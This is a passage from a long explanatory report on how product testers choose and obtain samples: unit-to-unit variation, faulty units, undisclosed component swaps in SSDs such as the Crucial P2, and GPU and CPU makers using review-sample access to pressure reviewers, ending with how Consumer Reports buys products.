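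Under these conditions, hand-picked units would even rank the products more reliably than single purchases. Suppose model B is truly 2 points better than model A. A tester who buys one random unit of each will wrongly rank A first about 32 percent of the time. If each maker instead supplies the best of ten units, this falls to about 21 percent, because hand-picked units vary less. A tester would need to buy three random units of each model to do as well.

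But the ranking can easily go wrong when either condition fails. If A's maker sends the best of ten units while B's sends an ordinary one, either out of honesty or because it didn't bother to choose, A will average 104.6 and B 102. A will then win about three quarters of the time, even though B is the better product.

Unequal variation can have the same effect even when both makers select equally hard. If B still averages 102 but its factory is more consistent, with a standard deviation of only 1, the best of ten will score about 103.5 for B and 104.6 for A. A comes out ahead because its units vary more, which also means more of its customers get a poor one.

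A reviewer with one unit per brand can't tell how much each model varies. If the units come from shops, the resulting mistakes don't favor any maker, but they can still be large. In the example, two random units of the same model typically differ by 4.2 points. Variation between units is also part of the reason single pairs of cards couldn't settle the R9 290X dispute.

### Batches, shops and regions

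Averaging three units reduces the typical error to 1.7 only if their deviations are independent. Units from one production batch may contain parts from the same delivery and be made on machines with the same settings, so they may all be slightly better or worse than the model's average.

Suppose the standard deviation of 3 has two sources. Batch averages have a standard deviation of 2, and units within a batch have a standard deviation of about 2.2. (The squares, 4 and 5, add up to 9.) The average of three units from three different batches still has a typical error of 1.7. If all three units come from one batch, the typical error is 2.4. Even with a hundred units from that batch, it would stay above 2, because the batch's deviation never averages out.

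Customers can rarely choose a batch, but a tester who buys in different shops, in different places or a few weeks apart is more likely to get units from several batches, though two shops may draw on the same warehouse. Serial numbers and production dates, where the maker prints them, can show whether the units came from different batches.

Some products, such as house paint and food, can also differ by region or climate on purpose, so Consumer Reports buys samples across the US. A tester who bought all the paint in one town would introduce a bias. Testing more tins from the same shop would confirm the result, even though it would still be wrong for readers elsewhere.

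### Faulty units

The bell curve describes units that work as intended, not faulty ones. Lensrentals (2013) defines a bad lens as one that falls outside the normal range of sample variation and is much worse. RTINGS.com's *Out-of-Spec Policy* reports that in 2016 the site found 2 of the 44 televisions and 1 of the 122 headphones it had bought to be defective, meaning unusable. It returns such units without testing them and buys new ones. Readers would learn little about the set they are likely to get if the site measured the picture of a television with a partly broken backlight.

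A second purchase also helps to show whether the fault was bad luck. If 5 percent of units have a certain fault, two random units will both have it in only 1 of 400 cases, so a second faulty unit suggests that the problem is common. Both units may also have come from one bad batch, which is a good reason to buy the replacement elsewhere. A customer once complained to Lensrentals that three copies of a lens were all slightly tilted. The company had tested over 60 copies of that lens, and every one was slightly tilted. A reviewer who kept exchanging copies until a straight one arrived would have hidden a flaw of the model.

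For the same reason, the tester should mention the first faulty unit even after replacing it. But a small sample will often miss a rare fault. If 5 percent of units are faulty, a tester who buys one has a 5 percent chance of seeing the fault, and one who buys ten has a 40 percent chance. Surveys of owners are better suited to finding rare faults. In a typical year, Consumer Reports invites roughly 3 million members to answer questions about the products they own, including whether those products have broken.

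Units that work but perform poorly are harder to deal with, because a tester with only one unit can't tell whether it is worse than average. RTINGS.com therefore relies on the brand to report that a unit is out of specification. The site then adds a note to the review, buys a second unit from a different retailer and repeats the tests whose results might improve significantly. If the second unit is significantly better, its measurements replace those of the first. If not, the brand can't object again for a year or until the site has reviewed ten more of the brand's products in that group, whichever comes first.

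The rule protects brands and readers from an unusually bad unit, and the penalty discourages brands from objecting to every review. But the rule pushes scores upward, because no brand will complain about an unusually good one. In the worked example, if the brand objected to every score below 100 and the tester then kept the better of the two results, the published scores would average about 101.4. Publishing the average of both units instead would reduce this to 100.6. RTINGS.com's bias should be smaller than 1.4 because it requires a significant improvement. It also posts the results of both units and acknowledges that the policy doesn't deal with better-than-normal units.

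### Guidance on the number of units

The ISO/IEC guide on comparative testing, which ISO confirmed in 2022, sets no minimum number of samples. In a passage about manufacturers who dispute a result, it describes further samples as appropriate "in the case of exceptional results". If testers bought more samples only after complaints, their results would have the same upward bias that RTINGS.com's rule produces, so they should also buy more when a product does surprisingly well.

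DIN's *Comparative testing* presents DIN 66054, the German standard for product tests, as a fuller definition of the ISO/IEC principles. The standard's current edition, DIN's *Warentest* (2017), has separate clauses on the number of samples, how to obtain them and how to make them anonymous. In practice, the number seems to be open to discussion. The 2009 edition of the Federation of German Industries' guide for industry experts who advise Stiftung Warentest (BDI, 2009) recommends that they discuss the number and purchase of samples where necessary.

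BDI also describes a check before publication. Under the edition of DIN 66054 then in force, the tester had to send each maker the main measurements of its product, with the unit's serial number and production date if available. The maker could then point out a faulty sample or an outlier and ask for a retest. This check can reveal a unit that is worse than usual, but again only the maker of a product that did badly has a reason to object.

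Lensrentals' experience suggests how many units are needed to measure variation between copies. For most lenses, its variation figure was fairly accurate after five copies and changed little after ten. But Lensrentals (2017) reports that many models needed 16 or 17 copies before the company was comfortable with the result, and a couple needed 35 or 40. A rental company already owns many copies of a lens, but a reviewer has to buy every extra unit. RTINGS.com says it would ideally test many units from a wide range of retailers but can't afford to.

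A tester with a limited budget can save extra purchases for cases where they might change the verdict, much as European authorities test further units of a product after the first one fails. If two models in the worked example are truly 10 points apart, testing one retail unit of each ranks them in the wrong order only about 1 percent of the time. The risk is 12 percent at 5 points and 32 percent at 2 points. Even with ten units of each model, the risk at 2 points would be about 7 percent.

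## Components changed after the reviews

Even precise results from testing ten units of a new product describe only the version on sale when the tester bought them. If the manufacturer later changes a component without announcing it, the results will describe a product that shops no longer sell. The best-documented cases involve solid-state drives (SSDs), which store a computer's files on memory chips.

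### Why makers change parts

A product name rarely commits the maker to particular parts. Adata specified only that the controller in its popular XPG SX8200 Pro drive came from Silicon Motion, a chip company that makes several controllers. Kingston's *NV3 PCIe 4.0 NVMe SSD* describes the drive's memory only as "3D".

SSD makers usually swap memory chips when demand is high and supply is low, according to Tom's Hardware's *Not-So-Solid State*. They may also do so to save money or because a chip maker has stopped producing the original part. Some changes improve the product. Samsung gave its 850 EVO newer memory that made it faster and more efficient, and sent the new version to reviewers. Crucial moved its MX500 to better memory when production of the old type ended.

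### How a cache hides slow memory

An SSD stores data in flash memory cells, and a separate chip, the controller, manages where the data goes. Triple-level cell (TLC) flash stores three bits per cell, and quad-level cell (QLC) flash stores four. QLC is cheaper because it holds a third more data in the same number of cells. But each cell has to hold one of 16 levels of charge instead of one of 8, so writing takes longer and the cells wear out sooner.

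Speed also depends on the number of dies, the separate pieces of silicon that hold the cells. The controller spreads data over several dies so that they can work at the same time. A drive of the same capacity with fewer, denser dies can read or write less data at once.

To make up for slow flash, most drives use a portion of it as a cache, in which each cell temporarily stores only one bit. Incoming data goes there first, and the drive moves it to ordinary storage later. A transfer that fits into the cache runs at the cache's speed, so a test that writes only a few gigabytes reveals very little about the flash behind it. Tom's Hardware writes to each drive continuously for 15 minutes to measure how large the cache is and how fast the drive runs once the cache is full.

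### The Crucial P2

Crucial rated the 500 GB version of its P2, a cheap SSD, at up to 940 MB/s for writing, but Tom's Hardware measured over 1,800 MB/s on the unit it received for its first review. The result was suspicious because makers normally have no reason to advertise half the speed their product can reach.

In August 2021, Tom's Hardware explained the low rating in *Unsavory Flash Swap*, which compares the review unit with a newer 500 GB P2. The drives had the same name and model number, and the only visible differences were a UK/CA mark on the packaging and a new firmware version. But under the label, the newer drive had two fewer memory packages. Using software that identifies an SSD's parts, the site found that Crucial had replaced 16 TLC dies of 256 gigabits each with 4 QLC dies of one terabit each and kept the same controller.

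| Measurement | Original P2 | Newer P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cache size | 24 GB | about 135 GB |
| Write speed before the cache is full | 1,850 MB/s | 1,160 MB/s |
| Write speed after the cache is full | 450 MB/s | 40 MB/s |

The newer drive copied a 50 GB folder at 98 MB/s, roughly a quarter of the original's speed, and read large files back at half the original's speed. Other tests that Tom's Hardware ran would not have revealed the problem. In a benchmark of light everyday use, the newer drive scored only a few points lower, and it loaded a game 0.05 seconds faster. It even looked like the better drive in ATTO, a free program that SSD makers often use to set their advertised speeds, because ATTO writes data that is unrealistically easy to compress.

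The larger cache explains some of these mixed results. Based on the figures in the table, writing 100 GB to an empty drive would take about three minutes on the original P2 and a minute and a half on the newer one, but writing 300 GB would take about 10 minutes on the original and 71 on the newer one. The newer drive's advantage on shorter writes also shrinks as the drive fills, because stored files leave less room for the cache. At one bit per cell, a 135 GB cache takes up practically all the flash in a 500 GB drive.

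Crucial replied that the P2 met its specification, which had allowed for QLC from the start. The newer drive did meet the advertised write speed, reaching 1,160 MB/s before its cache was full. But the reply suggests that Crucial was already planning for slower memory when reviewers received the faster kind. People who had read those reviews expected the measured performance, and nothing on the box indicated that it no longer applied.

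The original review unit contained an older generation of TLC flash than the one Crucial had described to reviewers, presumably because the company was using up its stock. Tom's Hardware therefore thought that a third version, with performance between the other two, might also be on sale.

Buying the drives anonymously would not have prevented the misleading reviews. The first P2 drives sold in shops also contained TLC, so a tester who bought one on launch day would have published much the same results as one who accepted a review unit.

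### Adata, Western Digital and Samsung

Adata's XPG SX8200 Pro had topped Tom's Hardware's list of the best SSDs for much of the time since 2018. Then buyers on Reddit noticed a different controller in new drives and sent the site readouts from their drives. Tom's Hardware used these to confirm the change in *Adata Switches to Slower Controller, NAND on SX8200 Pro*. The site asked Adata for a new 1 TB sample and bought another from an online marketplace.

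Both drives had a slower controller than the original review unit, running at 575 MHz instead of 650, but their flash differed from each other's. The one from Adata copied files 11 to 12 percent more slowly than the original, and the purchased one up to 41 percent more slowly. The purchased drive also had a cache of only about 12 GB, compared with 160 GB, and could not reach its advertised read and write speeds. Its one advantage was that its speed fell less sharply when the cache filled up.

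Tom's Hardware had only one drive from each source, so it could not show that Adata had deliberately sent the better version. Adata may have just sent what it had in stock. But if the site had relied on the supplied sample, it would have reported a modest loss of speed and missed the much larger loss in the retail drive. A tester who suspects a substitution should therefore buy the second unit, even if the maker is willing to supply it.

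Adata replied that it guaranteed every drive would perform to specification, but not that it would use a particular controller or brand of flash. The purchased drive fell short of specification in the site's tests, although Adata had protected itself by advertising speeds of "up to" a certain figure. Another version later appeared with flash from SK Hynix. Liu reports in *Adata Switches NAND on XPG SX8200 Pro SSD Again, Affecting Performance* that Adata didn't dispute this and said the drive's endurance rating was unchanged.

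Western Digital changed the flash in its WD Blue SN550 in June 2021. The Chinese site Expreview found that the new version was as fast as the old one until its 12 GB cache was full, and then wrote at 390 MB/s. Blocks and Files gives 610 MB/s for the original, which implies a drop of about 36%. HotHardware's *Western Digital Promises Greater Transparency After Sly Switch To Slower NAND* also reports a slowdown, but puts it at more than half.

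Western Digital went further than Crucial or Adata in its response. It acknowledged the change and promised a new model number for any future change that affected "any relevant published specifications". It also offered to replace affected drives, as reported in The FPS Review's *Western Digital Offers to Replace WD Blue SN550 SSDs That Perform Worse*. But under such a promise, a company that publishes only the speed with the cache could switch to slower flash behind it without having to change the model number.

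Samsung's 970 EVO Plus is harder to judge. In 2021 a Chinese YouTuber discovered that Samsung had replaced the controller with the one from its more advanced 980 Pro. Tom's Hardware's *Yes, Samsung Is Swapping SSD Parts Too* reports that the cache grew from 42 to 115 GB and that the drive wrote at 2,500 MB/s until the cache filled, up from 1,750. After that, the speed fell to 800 MB/s, compared with 1,500 for the old version.

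Which version is better depends on how much the owner writes at once. In the YouTuber's test with a 154 GB video file, the new drive finished very slightly ahead. At the measured speeds, the two versions would tie at about 160 GB, and the new one would take about 40 percent longer to transfer 300 GB. Few people move that much data at once, so most owners probably got a faster drive.

Samsung also did more than the others to mark the change at the time, altering the box, the part number and the data sheet, though not the product name. But the new data sheet no longer gave the write speeds for a full cache, which had fallen.

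### Variable parts in 2025 and 2026

Some manufacturers now vary the components from the start. Kingston sold the NV2 with four different controllers under one name. Tom's Hardware's *Kingston NV3 SSD Review* describes the NV2's successor, the NV3, as a "moving target" by design and warns that the drive a reader buys may differ from the one tested. NikKTech (2025) opened a 2 TB NV3 and found a Silicon Motion controller and QLC flash, whereas TechPowerUp lists the same model with a Phison controller and TLC flash.

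A shortage of memory chips has since increased the pressure to use whatever parts are available. Shilov (2026) reported in *'The retail SSD market has almost disappeared,' says Silicon Motion exec* that by June 2026 computer makers were buying finished drives from other companies because they could no longer get enough flash directly. In July, Morales (2026) reported in *Chinese YMTC SSDs make their way into retail Lenovo laptops* that the review site Notebookcheck had found a drive from the Chinese company YMTC in a ThinkBook and rated the drive below average for an office laptop. *Your new laptop might have an SSD brand you've never heard of* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) says that the same laptop can contain different drives depending on region and configuration, and that buyers can't easily tell which from the specifications. A review of one such laptop is therefore a poor guide to storage speed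 in the others, even if nobody has changed the components since launch.

Another report of a component change that summer turned out to be wrong. The game company Valve launched its Steam Machine, a small gaming PC, with a single 16 GB memory module because it couldn't buy enough 8 GB ones. A Valve engineer then said some later customers would get two 8 GB modules, which would be faster in certain games. *Valve's Steam Machine Echoes The Nintendo 3DS Display Chaos* (De Meo, 2026) called this a hardware lottery. Two days later, *'The more I hear, the more I want to keep my money'* (Allan, 2026) reported Valve's correction that every machine has the single module. If the engineer had been right, the reviews would have understated the performance of some later units.

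### Buying again

The most reliable way to catch a substitution is to buy the product again some months after the review. For an SSD, the tester can first use software to identify the controller and flash, and repeat the full tests only if either has changed. New firmware can alter performance even when the parts are identical, but a few measurements, including a long write that fills the cache, would detect that.

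Even with regular purchases, a tester discovers a change after a delay. If the tester buys a new unit every six months and the maker switches all production at a random time in between, the delay averages three months. A purchase may also miss a change that affects only part of the stock. If half the drives on sale contain the new parts, one purchase has a 50 percent chance of missing them. Three purchases from unrelated stock reduce this to about 12 percent.

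Which version of Adata's drive a buyer received could depend on where and when they bought it. The company told TechPowerUp that it had shipped the altered versions during 2020 but had resumed supplying the US with the original version of the 1 TB and 2 TB drives in December. An American tester who bought one of these in early 2021 might well have received the original and concluded that the components had never changed.

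Owners can help testers decide when to buy. Reddit users uncovered the Adata change, and their readouts cost the site nothing. One credible readout is enough to show that a version exists, though owners' reports can't show how common it is, because people who report a problem aren't a random sample. A new data sheet, a new part number or a shortage of the original component is also a good reason to buy again, but in 2026 shortages also make retail drives harder to find.

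### Revision numbers, specifications and updated reviews

Manufacturers could make most of this checking unnecessary by labeling their products properly. PCWorld asked them to put a revision number on any changed drive and "make sure people can see it". Samsung, however, put its new part number on the drive's label but not on the packaging, according to ChannelNews' *Samsung Caught Swapping Components In 970 Evo Plus SSDs*, so a customer would have had to recognize the redesigned box or open it to identify the new version. One Tom's Hardware reader doubted that many shops would list a 12-character part number and suggested calling the drive the 975 EVO Plus. A new name would be the clearest signal, because people search for reviews by name.

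A stricter specification would also help, by limiting how much worse the product can become. The P2's specification was too low to protect anyone who had relied on the reviews. For SSDs, a useful specification would state the type of flash and a minimum write speed with the cache full. Makers already hold drives for business customers to tighter standards, partly because a failure can cost those customers millions of dollars. Doing the same for cheap consumer drives would probably raise prices, and in a shortage it could leave a maker with nothing to sell under the old name. A maker can also rewrite a data sheet, as Western Digital and Samsung did, so customers would need to know which edition applied to their unit.

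When a product performs far above its specifications, as the first P2 did, the review should tell readers that the manufacturer has promised only the specified performance. When the parts vary widely between units, a reviewer can judge the whole range instead of the one unit tested. Tom's Hardware's *Kingston NV2 SSD Review* did not recommend that drive in most cases because a buyer might get much slower parts than the best ones available.

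Old reviews also need correcting, as they do when a developer changes an AI model without renaming it. After the P2 retest, Tom's Hardware added a dated warning and the new results to its *Crucial P2 SSD Review*, where people who searched for the drive would see them. Such corrections depend on someone noticing the change. A reader complained in the comments that the site had never updated its article on the Crucial BX500 after a similar move to QLC. The reviewer, Sean Webster, replied that he had only recently learned of the switch, and that he usually updated a review when the maker sent him the new version.

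## Access to review units as pressure on reviewers

Webster relied on makers to send him changed SSDs. Reviewers depend on makers even more at a product's launch, because only the maker can supply the product before it goes on sale. A reviewer who loses early access loses money, and a maker can exploit this without altering the units it sends.

### How the pressure works

Many review sites depend on advertising and on commissions from shops, so they lose money if they miss the peak in readers when an embargo ends. A site that would have to wait for the first day of sale without a manufacturer's sample therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the manufacturer, even if the company has never asked for praise.

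A small risk of losing access is enough to put pressure on a reviewer. Suppose a site publishes 40 launch reviews of one maker's products a year, and its editor thinks a scathing verdict carries a 5 percent risk of losing access for a year. The expected loss is two launch reviews, which is a lot to give up for a few blunt sentences in one review.

The pressure is stronger when few companies make a product. A headphone reviewer who falls out with one brand can still cover dozens of others. But a site that specializes in graphics cards can hardly do without Nvidia, which has 90 percent of the market according to *Nvidia’s RTX 5060 review debacle should be a wake-up call for gamers* (Hollister, 2025).

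A maker can restrict access by excluding a reviewer outright or by setting conditions on what the reviewer tests. It can also supply selectively, sending units only to some outlets or sending only the better version of a product, or deliver the unit or software it needs too late for a launch review. Conditions are the easiest of these to prove, because the maker has to communicate them to somebody. Selective supply and late delivery can also result from a real shortage, and a reviewer who gets nothing often doesn't learn why.

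### Nvidia's letter to Hardware Unboxed

On December 11, 2020, Hardware Unboxed, an Australian YouTube channel that tests computer parts, announced that Nvidia would no longer send it Founders Edition graphics cards. Nvidia said it objected to how the channel divided its attention between rasterization and ray tracing, two ways of drawing a game's images. Rasterization, the standard method, projects the shapes in a scene onto the screen. Ray tracing calculates the paths of light, which looks more realistic but takes much more computing power. Nvidia was promoting its RTX cards for their ray tracing.

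Bryan Del Rizzo, who handled public relations for Nvidia, complained that Hardware Unboxed's reviews focused "singularly on rasterization performance". He wrote that Nvidia would reconsider its decision to stop sending the channel review cards "should your editorial direction change". Hardware Unboxed could still ask for cards from the companies that build their own models around Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia promised to keep sending it drivers before launch.

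In *The ugly side of Nvidia*, Lal and Franco defended the channel's priorities, arguing that 99 percent of the games on the online store Steam used only rasterization. They also noted that Nvidia quoted Hardware Unboxed's praise ("Extremely impressive") for DLSS, its technology for raising a game's resolution with AI, on its own website. Lal and Franco wrote for TechSpot, which publishes written versions of the channel's reviews, so they were defending a partner. But their case against Nvidia doesn't depend on who was right about ray tracing. A company may tell a reviewer that a review neglects an important feature, and the reviewer can decide whether it's right. Nvidia went further by making the supply of cards depend on that decision.

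Nvidia apologized and withdrew the letter less than 48 hours after the announcement. Lal and Franco credit the reversal to support from the wider community, especially the influential YouTube channels Linus Tech Tips and Gamers Nexus. A small site could not count on such help. According to Lal and Franco, other outlets had already had similar trouble, but it was milder or the companies ignored them without explanation.

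Gamers Nexus also noted that the letter hurt reviewers who had not received one, because viewers would now suspect anyone who covered ray tracing of doing so on Nvidia's orders. Pressure on one reviewer can therefore make honest praise from others less credible.

### Drivers and previews for the RTX 5060

Nvidia's handling of the GeForce RTX 5060, a $299 graphics card, affected many more reviewers. The card went on sale on May 19, 2025, when much of the hardware press was in Taipei for the Computex trade fair. Nvidia did not release the driver to most reviewers until that day, and a gaming card is practically useless without one. TechSpot, Hardware Unboxed and three German outlets confirmed beforehand that they would not get it. heise online's *Nvidia launches the GeForce RTX 5060 in the middle of Computex* (2025) reports that some testers already had the card. According to Notebookcheck,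 Hardware Unboxed had obtained one weeks earlier but still could not publish a review at launch.

A few outlets got a driver early in return for accepting restrictions on their previews. heise online's *Nvidia significantly influences early tests of the GeForce RTX 5060* lists the conditions that the German magazine GameStar and others reported:

- The outlets could test five games: *Avowed*, *Cyberpunk 2077*, *Doom: The Dark Ages*, *Hogwarts Legacy* and *Marvel Rivals*.
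- They had to leave fourfold frame generation on for the RTX 5060.
- They could compare the card only with the RTX 3060 and the RTX 2060 Super, and expressly not with its direct predecessor, the RTX 4060.

Hollister adds that Nvidia also fixed the resolution, at 1080p, and the graphics settings.

The second and third conditions together distorted the comparison the most. With fourfold frame generation, the card draws one image and AI fills in up to three more before the next one. A card that draws 40 images a second can then display as many as 160. The two older cards lack this feature, so a chart could show the RTX 5060 with four times the frame rate of a card that draws just as many images. The game would look smoother, but it would not respond to the player four times as fast. Including the RTX 4060, which can generate one extra image for each one it draws, would have made the lead look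 much smaller. All five permitted games supported fourfold generation, but most PC games did not.

Independent reviews soon reported smaller gains. Hardware Unboxed tested 18 games and found that the RTX 5060 was on average 20 percent faster than the RTX 4060, but only 8 percent faster in *Star Wars Outlaws*. Hollister reports that the RTX 5060 often failed to beat the four-year-old RTX 3060 Ti.

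Before those reviews appeared, customers had little information except the previews and Nvidia's own figures. At a press briefing on May 14, an Nvidia manager said that the card would run *Cyberpunk 2077* "maxed out" at 148 frames per second. Hollister learned from the small print that the game ran at only 720p before DLSS enlarged the image, and that AI could have generated up to three of every four frames. At that ratio, AI would have generated all but 37 of the 148 frames each second. Nvidia had also paired the card with a $599 processor, which few buyers of a $299 graphics card would own.

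#### What Nvidia said

At the same briefing, Hollister asked whether no reviews would appear before readers could buy the card. Ben Berraondo, who led public relations for GeForce, replied, "Units will be available from May 19th." Hollister took this to suggest a shortage of cards. A journalist from Hardwareluxx asked about the driver, and Berraondo said it would be available to everyone on May 19.

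A shortage of cards may have played some part. Cunningham (2025), in *Nvidia RTX 5060/5060 Ti review*, notes that Nvidia and its partners were unusually slow to ship them to reviewers. But a shortage can't explain why testers who had a card got no driver, since Nvidia can copy a driver for free. The driver was also finished enough to test with, because the selected outlets were already using it.

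Gamers Nexus made a more serious allegation, that Nvidia had threatened to end the channel's access to Nvidia's experts on cooling and latency unless it published charts comparing cards using frame generation with cards that lacked it. The channel said it had recorded the phone calls and was prepared to release them. Nvidia did not respond to Hollister's repeated requests for comment on the allegations.

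GameStar disclosed the conditions in its preview, so readers had a warning that information was missing. They still could not learn from the disclosure how the RTX 5060 compared with the RTX 4060, and charts copied from a preview to social media may appear there without the warning.

### The 8 GB version of AMD's RX 9060 XT

Makers can also steer reviews by supplying only the more flattering version of a product, as Mazda might have done by lending a top-trim CX-5. In June 2025, AMD released the Radeon RX 9060 XT with either 16 GB of memory for $349 or 8 GB for $299. The two versions' names differed only in the memory size. A graphics card keeps a game's textures and other data in this memory, and once it is full, the game may stutter or lose detail. Many reviewers had already concluded that 8 GB was too little for a new card.

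AMD sent reviewers mostly the 16 GB version of the RX 9060 XT. TechPowerUp's *Reviewers Bemused by Restrictive Sampling of RX 9060 XT 8 GB Cards* (2025) quotes a message that Linus Tech Tips presented as AMD's explanation. According to the message, AMD had enabled reviews of both versions "based on regional market demand", and some publications elsewhere were getting the 8 GB card. Richard Leadbetter of Digital Foundry suspected that AMD had held back the 8 GB card because it knew how the press would receive it.

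Comments under the article give AMD's account some support. One reader had seen a Brazilian review of the 8 GB card and thought the card could do very well in poorer countries, where $50 matters more. Another wrote that Hardware Unboxed had received one on request and criticized it anyway. If so, AMD did not keep the card from every likely critic. But a customer who searched for "RX 9060 XT review" on launch day would have found almost only reviews of the more expensive card.

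Nvidia had done much the same in April, when TechPowerUp reported that reviewers had received only the 16 GB version of the RTX 5060 Ti. TechPowerUp's reviewer, who writes as W1zzard, bought the 8 GB version and planned to buy AMD's card too.

### AMD's Ryzen 9 9950X3D2

In April 2026, AMD did not send some of the best-known hardware reviewers a review unit of the Ryzen 9 9950X3D2, an $899 desktop processor with 16 cores. Its cores are split between two chips, each with a large extra cache of fast memory. The earlier 9950X3D, which launched at $700, had the extra cache on only one chip.

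AMD sent no review samples of its Ryzen 9 9950X3D2 processor to TechPowerUp, Gamers Nexus, the German site ComputerBase, Linus Tech Tips, JayzTwoCents or several others, according to TweakTown's *AMD sparks controversy by denying Ryzen 9 9950X3D2 review samples*. TweakTown also received none, though it had regularly received samples in the past. In *AMD 9950X3D2 Launch Backfires as Review Sample Controversy Erupts* (2026), Okazaki, an editor at the site NoobFeed, counted 14 reviews at launch, compared with more than 30 for AMD's previous gaming processor.

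TechPowerUp (2026) asked AMD for a sample and learned that none was available for it. W1zzard then tried several retailers, including some who had been friends for more than a decade. They said AMD had threatened serious consequences if the press got processors early. W1zzard suspected that AMD had picked outlets for samples that tended to be favorable or did not test in depth, and cited a review that had tried only one game, but he acknowledged that there was "no way to prove this".

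The instructions to shops are limited evidence of pressure on reviewers, because makers commonly forbid shops to sell products before the official date, and a rule for all customers would also cover journalists. W1zzard did find it unusual how strictly AMD enforced the rule against the press, who had often borrowed or bought early units from friendly retailers. Because shops could not supply those units, AMD alone decided who could publish a review on April 21, the day before the processor went on sale.

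Gamers Nexus went further and titled its video "Blacklisted by AMD". Its editor, Steve Burke, believed AMD was retaliating for an earlier video about the company's lobbying. Notebookcheck's *We hurt AMD's feelings* reports that the channel had also received no information about the processor before launch, and that AMD had switched to communicating with it through an outside agency after years of direct contact. These changes could reflect either deliberate exclusion or a reorganization of AMD's press work. Schroth (2026) reports in *Sorry Folks, No Ryzen 9 9950X3D2 Review Today* that JayzTwoCents, another channel without a sample, thought a blacklist unlikely.

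### Whether AMD favored friendly outlets

If AMD was trying to avoid criticism, it largely failed. Hardware Unboxed received a sample of the Ryzen 9 9950X3D2 and tested it in 14 games. It found that gaming performance was essentially the same as the 9950X3D's. The new processor was 4 percent faster in one processor benchmark and 7 percent faster in another, but its price was nearly 30 percent higher. The written version of the review on TechSpot calls it "very poor value", and Tom's Hardware's *AMD Ryzen 9 9950X3D2 review* calls it "a terrible value". HotHardware's *AMD Ryzen 9 9950X3D2 Dual Edition Review* was much more favorable, with "Ultimate No-Compromise CPU" in its headline. A TechPowerUp reader judged 6 of 14 headlines at least partly negative.

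This count rules out a list made up only of flatterers, but AMD could still have favored generous reviewers. For example, 60 percent of all reviewers might have chosen a partly negative headline, and AMD might have supplied the half whose past reviews were the most generous. If the correlation between past generosity and the new verdict were a moderate 0.5, about 44 percent of the published headlines would be partly negative, close to the actual 6 in 14, even if no reviewer had softened a verdict. Chance could also produce this result, since 14 outlets drawn at random from the same reviewers would publish six or fewer such headlines about 15 percent of the time.

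AMD may also have chosen reviewers for ordinary reasons. Okazaki reports second-hand, in *AMD Ryzen 9 9950X3D2 Review Sampling Controversy Explained* (2026), that AMD cited a shortage of units and wanted developers to have them first. AMD aimed the processor at developers and creators, and it sent ServeTheHome, a site about servers and workstations, a complete test kit with a motherboard, memory and a cooler. Such a plan would make gaming channels a low priority. But Hardware Unboxed is a gaming channel too, and a TechPowerUp reader pointed out that the magazine PC Games Hardware had also received a sample.

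Okazaki's explanation is that AMD's regional offices made different choices. YouTubers outside the US seemed to get samples, while AMD appeared to prefer written media in the US. Hardware Unboxed got its processor through AMD's Australian agency. This would account for the missing American channels, but not for ComputerBase, a German site that publishes written reviews.

The shortage is hard to assess. Tom's Hardware's *Where to buy AMD's Ryzen 9 9950X3D2* found the processor at several large shops for $899 a day after launch, so AMD had evidently made more than a few dozen. But reviewers need theirs earlier, and the first units may have been scarce. Schroth, whose site also received no sample, compared the launch to that of the 3800XT, an earlier minor update for which AMD had also sought little press. A company may not bother to send many samples of a product it expects to sell in small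 numbers and replace soon.

On this evidence, AMD's choices probably reduced the amount of thorough criticism available on the first day, whatever its motive. The claim that AMD punished particular critics remains unproven. The case against Nvidia over the RTX 5060 is much stronger, because the reported conditions were designed to favor the card.

### Measuring the effect on verdicts

These disputes do not show how much the fear of losing access changes what reviewers write. Comparing scores for supplied products with scores for purchased ones could easily give a misleading answer, because reviewers who normally get free samples tend to buy the products that makers would rather not send, such as the 8 GB cards. The purchased products might then score lower because they were worse, even if every reviewer was honest.

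A better test would compare reviews of the same product by outlets that bought it and outlets that received it from the maker. This removes differences between products but not between reviewers, since the maker may have supplied the more generous ones. To tell whether access softened the reviews, a researcher would also need each outlet's past scores, ideally from before and after it gained or lost access. If an outlet's scores rose relative to other outlets' once the samples began to arrive, that would suggest softening. If its relative scores stayed the same, any gap between the supplied and purchasing outlets would more likely come from the maker's choice of reviewers.

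A reader can correct for the bias by looking for the missing critics a week later if the maker only selects the reviewers. But if reviewers soften their own verdicts, waiting helps only when some of the later reviews come from people who don't depend on the maker.

### What buying changes

A reviewer who buys every unit can publish a harsh verdict without losing access to the next one. The German magazine c't and its sister site heise online have largely worked this way since 2018, when Nvidia began to require a far-reaching non-disclosure agreement for advance information. Their editors never signed it. According to heise online, they test GeForce cards after the launch, using cards they have bought or borrowed from Nvidia's partners. Borrowing leaves them somewhat dependent on the partners, but there are several, so losing one would matter less than losing Nvidia.

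Testers who buy a product can also choose which version to test and need not accept the manufacturer's conditions. Anyone who bought an RTX 5060, for example, could compare it with the RTX 4060 in any game. But buying a card does not replace the conversations with engineers that Gamers Nexus says Nvidia threatened to end.

Buying a product also does not make the review earlier. A tester who bought the RTX 5060 on May 19 could not warn the people who ordered one that morning. That tester was hardly later than the reviewers who had received cards, though, because they all got the driver on the same day. Getting hardware early is an advantage only if the maker also supplies whatever is needed to run it. Customers who bought before the reviews came out still had some protection because, as Hollister noted, many could return the card.

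Waiting for later reviews did less harm to readers in the case of the 9950X3D2. TweakTown reports that 14 reviews were available before the first day of sale, and that many of the outlets AMD had passed over bought the processor and published later. According to Okazaki, Hardware Unboxed passed its sample on to Gamers Nexus. Such sharing weakens a maker's control as long as at least one independent outlet receives a unit, but the maker can stop supplying that outlet next time. TechPowerUp had no plans to buy the processor, but W1zzard offered to test it in 50 applications and 14 games if AMD sent a sample, even well after the launch.

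## How Consumer Reports and Stiftung Warentest buy

Consumer Reports and Stiftung Warentest buy the products they rate, so they don't depend on manufacturers for samples or let them choose the unit. W1zzard, by contrast, would have tested AMD's processor even weeks after the launch, but only if AMD sent one. The two organizations differ more in how much they tell manufacturers before the results come out.

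### From market research to the laboratory at Consumer Reports

Consumer Reports decides how it will test a type of product before the samples arrive. According to Consumer Reports, its staff collect data on the market and on what its members care about, then work out the test methods and schedule. AppleInsider's *Inside Consumer Reports*, an account of a May 2018 visit to the organization's headquarters, adds that market analysts look for models that are widely available or unusual. Every product in a category then goes through the same tests, so a maker can't steer the comparison toward its strengths the way Nvidia did when it limited previews of the RTX 5060 to five games.

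Shoppers then buy the chosen models in stores and on websites once they are on sale to the public. Some are employees, and others are "secret shoppers", who buy without revealing whom they work for. They all pay the full retail price, which also makes the purchase less conspicuous, because asking for a press discount would reveal the test. Online orders are harder to disguise than store purchases because the seller gets a name, a delivery address and usually a card number, none of which should point to a test laboratory.
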